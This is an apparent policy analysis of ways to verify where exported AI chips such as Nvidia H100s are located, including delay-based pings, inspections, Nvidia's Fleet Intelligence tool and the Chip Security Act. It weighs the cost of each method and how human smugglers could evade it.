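A rule that covers only new exports would eventually cover most of the computing power outside the United States and China, but it would miss a great deal in its first two years. Suppose this stock starts at 1.6 million H100-equivalents and doubles every year. The Chip Security Act would give Commerce a year to write its final rule, so the stock would reach about 3.2 million before the rule applied. Those chips would still make up half of the stock one year after the rule took effect, and an eighth after three years.

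### What a retrofit needs

| What the method needs | Examples | Chips already sold that it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A part in the chip's own package | Built-in radio | None |
| A part in the server or building | Modem, roof antenna, fixed camera | Those whose owner allows the installation |
| A firmware update | Faster or more secure signing | Those with a suitable identity key |
| A software agent | Signed pings, inventory reports | Connected chips of a supported model |
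| Access to the building | Inspection, video walkthrough | Any chip that is still there |
| A courier | Return request | Those that can be removed and tested |
| Nothing from the owner | IP lookup | Those that contact a company that keeps logs |

Software is the cheapest retrofit, since one program can run on thousands of servers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, estimates location from response times. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports Nvidia's statement that the signed reports the tool relies on work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation that made up much of the supply in 2023 and 2024.

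Hopper chips have identity keys, which Nvidia uses for confidential computing, so the obstacle may be missing software support rather than missing hardware. If so, an update could add that support, but only Nvidia can sign firmware that its chips will accept, and the owner would have to install it. Until then, a regulator who wants strong evidence about an H100 has to send an inspector or ask for the chip.

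### Cooperative owners, reluctant owners and smugglers

A cooperative owner can use almost any of these methods. It would have to install the agent, let it connect to an outside server, keep repair records and occasionally admit an inspector. For a cloud company that already tracks its equipment, this is a modest amount of work.

The large American cloud companies are the obvious members of this group. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so the five companies' entire share could in theory be there. All five have data centers abroad, but the ownership figure does not show how many of the chips outside the United States belong to cooperative owners.

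Some owners do not want to answer questions about their chips. A cloud company in Johor might have every chip in the rack where it is licensed to be, but rent half of them to Chinese customers it does not want to name. A reseller might have lost track of the chips it sold. Such an owner can turn an inspector away, decline to install an agent or disconnect the cluster from the internet. Of the methods in the table, only the IP lookup works without the owner's consent, and it produces weak evidence. The others need the owner to cooperate, either because the law requires it or because the owner wants something in return.

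Users of chips already smuggled into China can't be counted on to help locate them. A careless user might reveal a chip's location by connecting it from a Chinese address. Otherwise, the practical course is to go back to the last legal owner and either inspect the declared site or ask the owner to produce a few randomly chosen chips. This can show that chips are missing and who was responsible for them, but not where they went.

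### What the law requires for older chips

Export controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States. Sending an H100 from Malaysia to China requires a license even if the chip has been in Malaysia since 2023. But the law mostly does not require anyone to prove that the chip has not moved.

The Chip Security Act would only partly fill this gap. The June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee requires a security mechanism for a chip that "is exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred". In US export law, an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. The requirement would therefore not apply to a chip that stays in the same company's rack for the same purpose. If the company sold the chip to another company in the same country in 2028, the requirement would apply from then on.

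Another clause seems to cover chips exported before the law takes effect. It would allow Commerce to verify the ownership and location of a chip that "has been exported" and to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, with no stated limit on when the chip was exported. But Commerce could demand information for the record only from companies involved with a chip "being exported", a narrower phrase. Commerce might therefore be able to check an older chip but not require its owner to provide information.

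The text also does not direct Commerce to require location mechanisms that involve physically changing the hardware. Any stronger mechanisms Commerce chose after its later reviews would apply when a chip is exported or transferred, so they would also miss older chips that are not exported or transferred again.

The conditions in existing licenses apply only to chips that needed a license. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), BIS confirmed in June that advanced chips need a license if they are destined, anywhere outside the United States, for a company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Many other buyers in Malaysia and Singapore needed no license before November 2026, so they have no license conditions to follow.

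Export conditions, where they exist, may not concern a chip's location. In January 2026, the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for licensed exports to China. One requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and another requires an outside laboratory to examine each shipment before it leaves the United States. The Validated End User program's requirement for half-yearly inventories, if still in force, is closer to a location check.

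The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to chips already abroad. BIS requires a license if a data center that received its chips for another purpose later starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips was not involved in the original export.

The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 points. About 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, reach the threshold. The Malaysian company with 1,000 chips would exceed it if its chips were H100s and it rented them all to Chinese firms.

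Data centers that were already over the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a license. BIS warns of "future export restrictions" for those that don't, which means they may not be able to buy more chips.

BIS's authority over past rentals is open to dispute. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing services. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". In any case, the rule governs who uses the chips, and an owner could comply with it without proving where they are.

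A future law could apply to chips regardless of when they were exported by regulating their operation. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Representative Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced accelerator. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect. Chips already sold would probably need new firmware, which smugglers would have a strong incentive not to install.

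### Nvidia's own leverage

Nvidia can require more than the law does because its customers want things from it, such as partner status. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia must register with Fleet Intelligence if they want to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relayed the report on November 6, said that Nvidia was not immediately available for comment. In October, MIT Technology Review had asked Nvidia whether the Fleet Intelligence software could prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly and called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket", according to Bot Mutiny.

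Nvidia changed its public position on November 30, when it announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States. This extends the reported rule beyond Southeast Asia and beyond companies seeking partner status. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-center chips.

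Nvidia has not said how many of the 100,000 are abroad. If all of them were outside the United States and China, and each were a Blackwell chip equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, they would make up about a sixth of the stock there. The real share is probably lower. Voltgrid News also points out that Nvidia has given no starting date, no list of covered models and no penalty for refusing. It is therefore unclear whether a neocloud would have to register the chips it bought in 2024 or only those it buys in future.

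Nvidia's strongest leverage is its supply of new chips, since a neocloud that gets none falls behind its competitors. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved for chips. He also worried that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

Nvidia seems to be using this leverage in other ways too. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must name their customers and each customer's needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. A few days earlier, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore,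 Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Such a halt affects honest and dishonest buyers alike, so it gives owners a reason to cooperate only if Nvidia resumes shipments to those who do.

Withholding software updates or repairs is a weaker way to make owners disclose where their chips are. Nvidia could make new drivers available only to chips that report their location, and a user who stayed on an old driver would gradually lose access to new features and security fixes. But the old driver would keep working, and a single legitimate customer could pass a new one on to others. Nvidia could also refuse to repair a chip until the owner shows where it is. This would put pressure on a company with thousands of chips under warranty, but smugglers' customers already manage without official service. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small firms in China repairing A100 and H100 chips.

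### What silence shows

A chip that never reports may be in China, but it may also be switched off, scrapped, or running in a cluster that its owner keeps offline for security. The strength of a missing report as evidence depends mainly on how many lawfully held chips also fail to report.

Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 200 of them, and none of those 200 report. If reporting is voluntary and 90 percent of the other chips do not take part, another 8,820 chips do not report. A chip that does not report then has a 2.2 percent chance of having been diverted, hardly more than the 2 percent for any chip on the list. If reporting is compulsory and only 3 percent of the other chips miss the deadline, that number falls to 294 and the chance rises to about 40 percent.

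BIS could then ask the owners for explanations. If it confirmed a harmless reason for nine in ten of the chips that were not diverted, about 29 of them would remain alongside the 200 diverted ones, so about 87 percent of the remaining chips would be diverted ones. The explanations need checking, since a smuggler can also claim to have scrapped a chip. An inspector could ask to see the broken chip or visit the offline cluster.

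Chips usually fail one at a time, so a whole shipment going silent at once can indicate smuggling. A power cut can also silence a whole site, but those chips should come back online within days.

The Chip Security Act's June text would allow, but not oblige, Commerce to require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. The mechanism would be required only for chips exported or transferred under the new rule, so an older chip's failure to respond would usually not break any rule.

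Somebody would also have to build the registry for those older chips retroactively. Chipmakers know which serial numbers they sold and to whom, and BIS could ask current owners to declare their chips by a deadline. The undeclared chips would include smuggled ones, but also scrapped ones and ones whose owners had never heard of the request. The sales records would show investigators which buyer to ask first about each chip.

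## How do the methods compare with timing, and what do they cost?

Signed pings are the only remote method that can prove a chip's identity, its location and the time in one exchange. But they are imprecise, and they work only while the chip's key stays secret. The table compares delay-based verification with the alternatives, and its last column lists which of the three claims a genuine result supports.

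| Method | Ease of falsifying | Added hardware | Precision | Chips already sold | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based verification | Hard without the chip's key | Landmark servers | About 10 to 1,000 km | Connected chips with software support | Identity, place, time |
| Satellite navigation | Easy | Receiver and roof antenna | 3 to 100 m, for the antenna | If the owner installs it | Place of the antenna, time |
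| IP geolocation | Very easy | None | Country at best, for the gateway | If a server's contacts keep logs | Rough place of the gateway, time |
| Cell towers or Wi-Fi, reported by the server | Easy | Modem or Wi-Fi receiver | 50 to 500 m in cities | If the owner installs it | None, if the owner controls the report |
| Cell position measured by the operator | Easy: leave the modem behind | Modem in each server | Tens of meters to several km | If the owner installs it | Place of the SIM card, time |
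| On-site inspection | Hard if inspectors test the chips | None | The exact building | Any chip still there | Identity and place, on one day |
| Video inspection | Moderate | Cameras | The building, if the location is genuine | Any chip still there | Time; identity only from labels |
| Random return request | Moderate; easier near a border | Test equipment at embassies | About a day's travel | Chips the owner can remove | Identity; place only through the deadline |
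| Operator certification | Very easy | None | Whatever the company states | Any | None |
| Hardware attestation | Hard without the key | None | None | Chips with a supported key | Identity, time |

### Disputed entries

How hard timing is to falsify depends on how the verifier uses the measurement. If the verifier treats it as a strict limit on the chip's distance, a smuggler gains nothing by delaying the answer. If the verifier uses it to estimate the chip's location, it must know how delay usually relates to distance. IAPS describes landmark servers pinging one another to calibrate this. This estimate is tighter, but a smuggler can shift it by slowing some of the answers or by renting dark fiber (unused cable), which avoids the congestion and detours that the calibration assumes.

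The precision figures differ for a similar reason. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error under 10 km where landmarks are dense, but its own example of a strict upper limit on distance is much less precise. A message from a chip in central Tokyo takes 4.665 ms one way to reach a landmark in Osaka, about 400 km away. This puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark, which makes a location in China implausible. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, which raises the limit to 4,848 km. Both Shanghai and Tokyo are within that distance, so the verifier can't distinguish a smuggled chip from one in Japan on a slow connection.

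Calibration can't fully solve this, because some routes are very indirect. In the data IAPS used, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

It is also unclear how many older chips timing can locate. Nvidia's tool produces its signed reports only on Blackwell and later chips, but Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful rudimentary prototype for the older H100.

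### 500 missing chips

Malaysia is a realistic test case. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has a license for 10,000 chips and secretly sends 500 of them, about 63 servers, to Shenzhen. The other 9,500 stay in the licensed data center.

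| Check | If the company does not hide the move | If it prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Signed pings | All 500 chips answer late or not at all | The same, unless it has extracted their keys |
| One satellite receiver per hall | No alarm | No alarm |
| Daily IP lookup | Up to 500 chips connect from China | No alarm: their traffic leaves through Malaysia |
| Operator locates a modem in each server | About 63 modems appear in China | No alarm: the modems stay behind |
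| Server reports nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi | About 63 servers report Chinese networks | No alarm: it falsifies the reports |
| Inspection of 59 random chips | 95% chance of finding a gap | 95% if inspectors test the chips; near zero if they only read copied labels |
| Live video of 59 random chips | 95% chance of finding a gap | Near zero with well-labeled dummies |
| 59 random return requests | 95% chance that one fails | 78% if half of the requested chips get back from China in time |
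| Company certification | An honest count shows the gap | No alarm |
| Signed attestations without timing | 500 silent chips if they are offline | No alarm if they stay connected |

The distance between Singapore and China makes the ping test fairly easy. The nearest large Chinese city to Singapore is Sanya, on Hainan island. It is about 2,000 km away, so a round trip would take more than 13 ms even by radio. A round trip between a landmark in Singapore and a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes at least 3 ms through fiber, so a 13 ms limit leaves about 10 ms for detours and processing.

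Some legitimate chips will still miss the limit because of repairs or bad connections. If 3 percent of the 9,500 do, the list of flagged chips will contain those 285 and the 500 smuggled ones, so 64 percent of the chips on it will be smuggled. IAPS feared that more than half of legitimate chips might fail a strict limit, though that seems unlikely this close to a landmark. If half did, the list would have 5,250 chips, and fewer than one in ten would be in China.

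IP lookups would produce a different pattern of false alarms because all the chips in a data center may share one public address. If the database puts that address in the wrong country, it misplaces all 9,500 honest chips at once.

Inspections rarely raise false alarms, but a sample of 59 chips will include only about three of the 500 missing ones, which is enough to start an investigation. To identify all 500, inspectors have to check every server, which would take one person about 208 hours. A ping system lists the individual suspect chips from the start.

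### What CSET found

The most systematic comparison is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET. It covers five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms. Geolocation mechanisms include satellite navigation, methods based on surrounding networks, and pings. Feldgoise explained the study's results to Tavenner.

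Only physical inspections and pings met all four of CSET's criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable). Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

Cost was not one of the four criteria, so CSET compared the two remaining methods in a separate model. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated each method's cost and the expected number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Feldgoise still said that pings have "serious limitations", and CSET wants inspections to supplement them.

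Running so many scenarios tests whether a result holds for different combinations of inputs, but it cannot test an assumption that all the scenarios share. For example, if every scenario assumed that smugglers could not extract keys, the model would not show what happens when they can.

Inspections cost much less per chip at large sites, because the sample an inspector needs is hardly bigger than at small ones. For a rough estimate, suppose an inspection costs $10,000 including travel, and the roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China are in data centers with 1,000 chips each. Visiting all 1,600 sites once a year would cost $16 million. If each data center held 10,000 chips instead, there would be only 160 sites, and the visits would cost $1.6 million.

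Avellar and Grunewald estimate that running a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By that estimate, annual inspections would cost more than pings if the sites were small and less if they were large. But a company could move its chips the day after an annual inspection, whereas a server can ping them daily. Monthly visits to the 160 large sites would cost $19.2 million a year, more than the high estimate for pings.

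The result also depends on what counts as a detected chip. An inspector's sample may include only three of 500 missing chips but lead investigators to the rest. Counting all 500 makes inspections look over 160 times more productive than counting only the three.

In this sketch, inspections could do better than timing where sites are few and large. CSET's model never produced that result, perhaps because its pings were cheaper, its visits cost more or were more frequent, or its criteria for a detection were stricter.

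Chips detected per dollar is also an incomplete measure of the benefit, because it doesn't count smuggling deterred by the prospect of an inspection. Feldgoise expects location checks to raise the cost of smuggling as well as generate leads, but says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### The other ratings and the price of timing

Avellar and Grunewald rated six ways to check a chip's location by how well they work and how much access they require.

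| Method | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Directed video walkthroughs | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald rate only timing as both highly effective and not invasive. The "high" rating seems generous, because they also explain how an adversary could use dark fiber or take over a landmark server. IAPS likewise judges that moderately and highly advanced adversaries can manipulate delay-based methods. Dark fiber would not help an adversary against a strict limit in Malaysia, but a compromised server could report a false response time.

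The two studies disagree mainly about return requests and video, which CSET considers not secure enough. They also treat cost differently. Avellar and Grunewald weighed the direct expense, the burden on companies and the difficulty for BIS, but did not build a cost model. Much like CSET, they recommend using pings for routine monitoring and sending inspectors to cases that look suspicious.

Cost estimates for timing vary widely. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million, plus the annual cost of the landmark servers. IAPS's 2024 report estimated that a system limited to catching smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed at most several dozen landmark servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run.

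At those prices, 50 servers would cost at most $150,000 to set up and $325,000 a year to run. An annual budget of $12.5 million could cover the running costs of more than 1,900 servers, even at IAPS's highest price. The higher estimate therefore seems to allow for a much larger network or for expenses beyond the servers. Avellar and Grunewald do recommend many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion, where a small network would leave the most doubt.

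Even the highest estimate is small compared with the price of the chips. Spread over 1.6 million H100-equivalents, $12.5 million is about $8 per chip each year, or roughly $78,000 a year for a data center with 10,000 chips. Putting a cellular modem in each of that data center's 1,250 servers would cost a one-time $62,500 to $312,500, plus subscriptions, and would locate only the modems. One satellite receiver per hall would cost a few hundred dollars plus installation, but would not detect the 500 missing chips.

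The prices for timing don't include the cost of following up on alarms. BIS would still have to ask companies for explanations, check repair records and sometimes send an inspector. If half of all honestly reported chips failed the test, this work could cost far more than the servers.

### Checks that fail together

A second check is useful only if it can catch what the first one misses. Suppose each of two checks misses 20 percent of smuggling schemes. If they fail for unrelated reasons, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, get past both, but if they always miss the same schemes, 20 percent still get through.

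Pings and hardware attestation often share a weakness, because the same chip key can sign both responses. If someone extracted that key, as Tee and Happel warn is possible, a decoy in Malaysia could pass both checks. Signing satellite coordinates with the same key would not help.

An inspection can remove this dependence only if the inspector does more than request another signature. Asking the device to run a demanding task would expose the decoy, because a small device with a stolen key can't do an accelerator's work. A return request would also expose it, because embassy staff would see the device in person.

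Checks based on paperwork also tend to fail together. A company's certification, its shipping documents and the serial numbers on its servers can all match because the same employee prepared them. In the Super Micro case, switching on one server could have exposed the alleged dummy servers, but another document with the same serial numbers would not have.

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence estimates where chips are by combining communication delays with data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. A small program on the customer's servers collects the health, integrity and inventory data, so these are not independent of each other. An owner who could alter the program's reports might falsify the inventory and health data together. A signed, timed answer is harder to falsify because the server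 at the other end measures the delay.

Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. The visits and the software are technically different checks, but Nvidia carries out both. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool's records feed BIS audits, so BIS would gain more independence from an inspector it chose than from another Nvidia employee.

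### Pings first, then inspectors

The most useful combination is to use pings to choose where inspectors look. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* quotes Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that BIS has "no idea" which chips abroad it should investigate first. Even a country-level result would let BIS separate chips that smugglers have very likely not moved from those that need a closer look.

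This can save inspectors a lot of work. In the Malaysian case, 64 percent of the 785 chips on the suspect list are missing. An inspector who asks to see three chips chosen at random from the list has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Without the list, the inspector would need 59 checks for the same chance.

| Chips in China | Honest chips that fail the ping test | Share of the suspect list that is in China | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
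|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3% | 64% | 3 |
| 500 | 50% | 10% | 30 |
| 100 | 3% | 25% | 11 |

Without pings, it takes 299 checks to detect a diversion of only 100 chips. Pings therefore save the most checks when few chips have been diverted, because random sampling detects small diversions poorly. The number of checks saved falls quickly if many chips that haven't been diverted also fail the ping test.

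Inspectors should still check some chips that passed. If the company has extracted the keys and all 500 smuggled chips appear to answer from Malaysia, the suspect list contains only 285 chips that were not smuggled, and checking only those will turn up nothing missing. About 57 random checks among the chips that passed would give a 95 percent chance of finding the fraud. BIS would not need to do this at every site, since finding one company with extracted keys would be a reason to distrust pings elsewhere.

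Other methods can cover cases that pings miss. Shipping records and hidden trackers can track chips in transit, and inspections can check offline data centers. The CAIS Action Fund notes that the Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits of these data centers.

### Is it feasible?

Industry groups have long questioned whether tracking would work. According to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others called the Chip Security Act's requirements "burdensome" in July 2025 and asked for a review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale" because it would require vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive verification.

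The first part of this objection is much weaker now that Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 chips and the company plans to require it for non-US neoclouds. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's description of the move as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Country-level timing also needs less infrastructure than continuous tracking. AI Frontiers argues that the chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmark servers, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update.

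The number of chips running Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not show how well the software withstands cheating. Nvidia introduced it as an optional tool, and customers who volunteer are unlikely to be smugglers. A convincing test would have a skilled team try to make chips in one country appear to be in another, and would also measure how often chips failed the check when their reported location was true.

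Data center operators would also have to open a controlled connection to the landmark servers and keep it working, because firewalls often block unexpected traffic. Honest customers already face other new requirements. Rudometkin told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had passed background checks now had to go through another layer of compliance, though Rudometkin supports the rules if they help the right people get chips.

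### Privacy and back doors

Customers abroad may worry that a chip that reports its location to an American server could also send data or accept commands to shut down. Transformer reports that Nvidia treats worries about tracking and back doors as the same commercial problem, because both make foreign customers trust its products less.

A ping requires only a short signed answer, so it does not have to give anyone access to customers' data or control over the chip. The CAIS Action Fund therefore rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. It also says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

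That assurance does not fit the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act very well, because Commerce could keep its own record of where each chip is and who has it. Governments and competitors could use such records to learn where a company is building large clusters, so it matters who holds them and for how long.

Critics also have reason to worry that location checks could lead to remote shutdown. IAPS says its proposed system would not allow invasive, one-sided monitoring, because chip owners would use it to support their own claims. But it also suggests that regulators could later disable or slow down chips that are in forbidden places or can't verify their location. Although this would make enforcement much stronger, it would also mean that a network fault, a software bug or a stolen administrator's password could shut down a hospital's or bank's servers. Congress could require pings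 while prohibiting remote shutdown, but foreign customers would have to trust that the prohibition would last.

### What location checks cannot catch

Location checks can only cover registered chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. If the front companies ordered the chips directly from the factory, tracking Nvidia's exports would not have revealed the deception. Catching such a scheme requires checking who is ordering the chips before the factory fills the order.

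Tech Policy Press also objects that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it remotely. If the Malaysian company had kept all 10,000 chips and rented 2,000 to a Chinese customer, it could have passed every test in this comparison honestly.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a separate audit for this. The cloud company would report how much computing each customer received, calculated as

total operations = peak operations per second × average utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

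An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A customer using 2,000 of them for 30 days at 40 percent of that speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Auditors could compare this total with billing records and electricity use. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective. They note that a customer could avoid a limit by renting smaller amounts from several companies, so the companies would have to share information about their customers.

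Location checks could make such audits more important. If they make smuggling chips riskier and more expensive, Chinese companies have more reason to rent the same computing power abroad.
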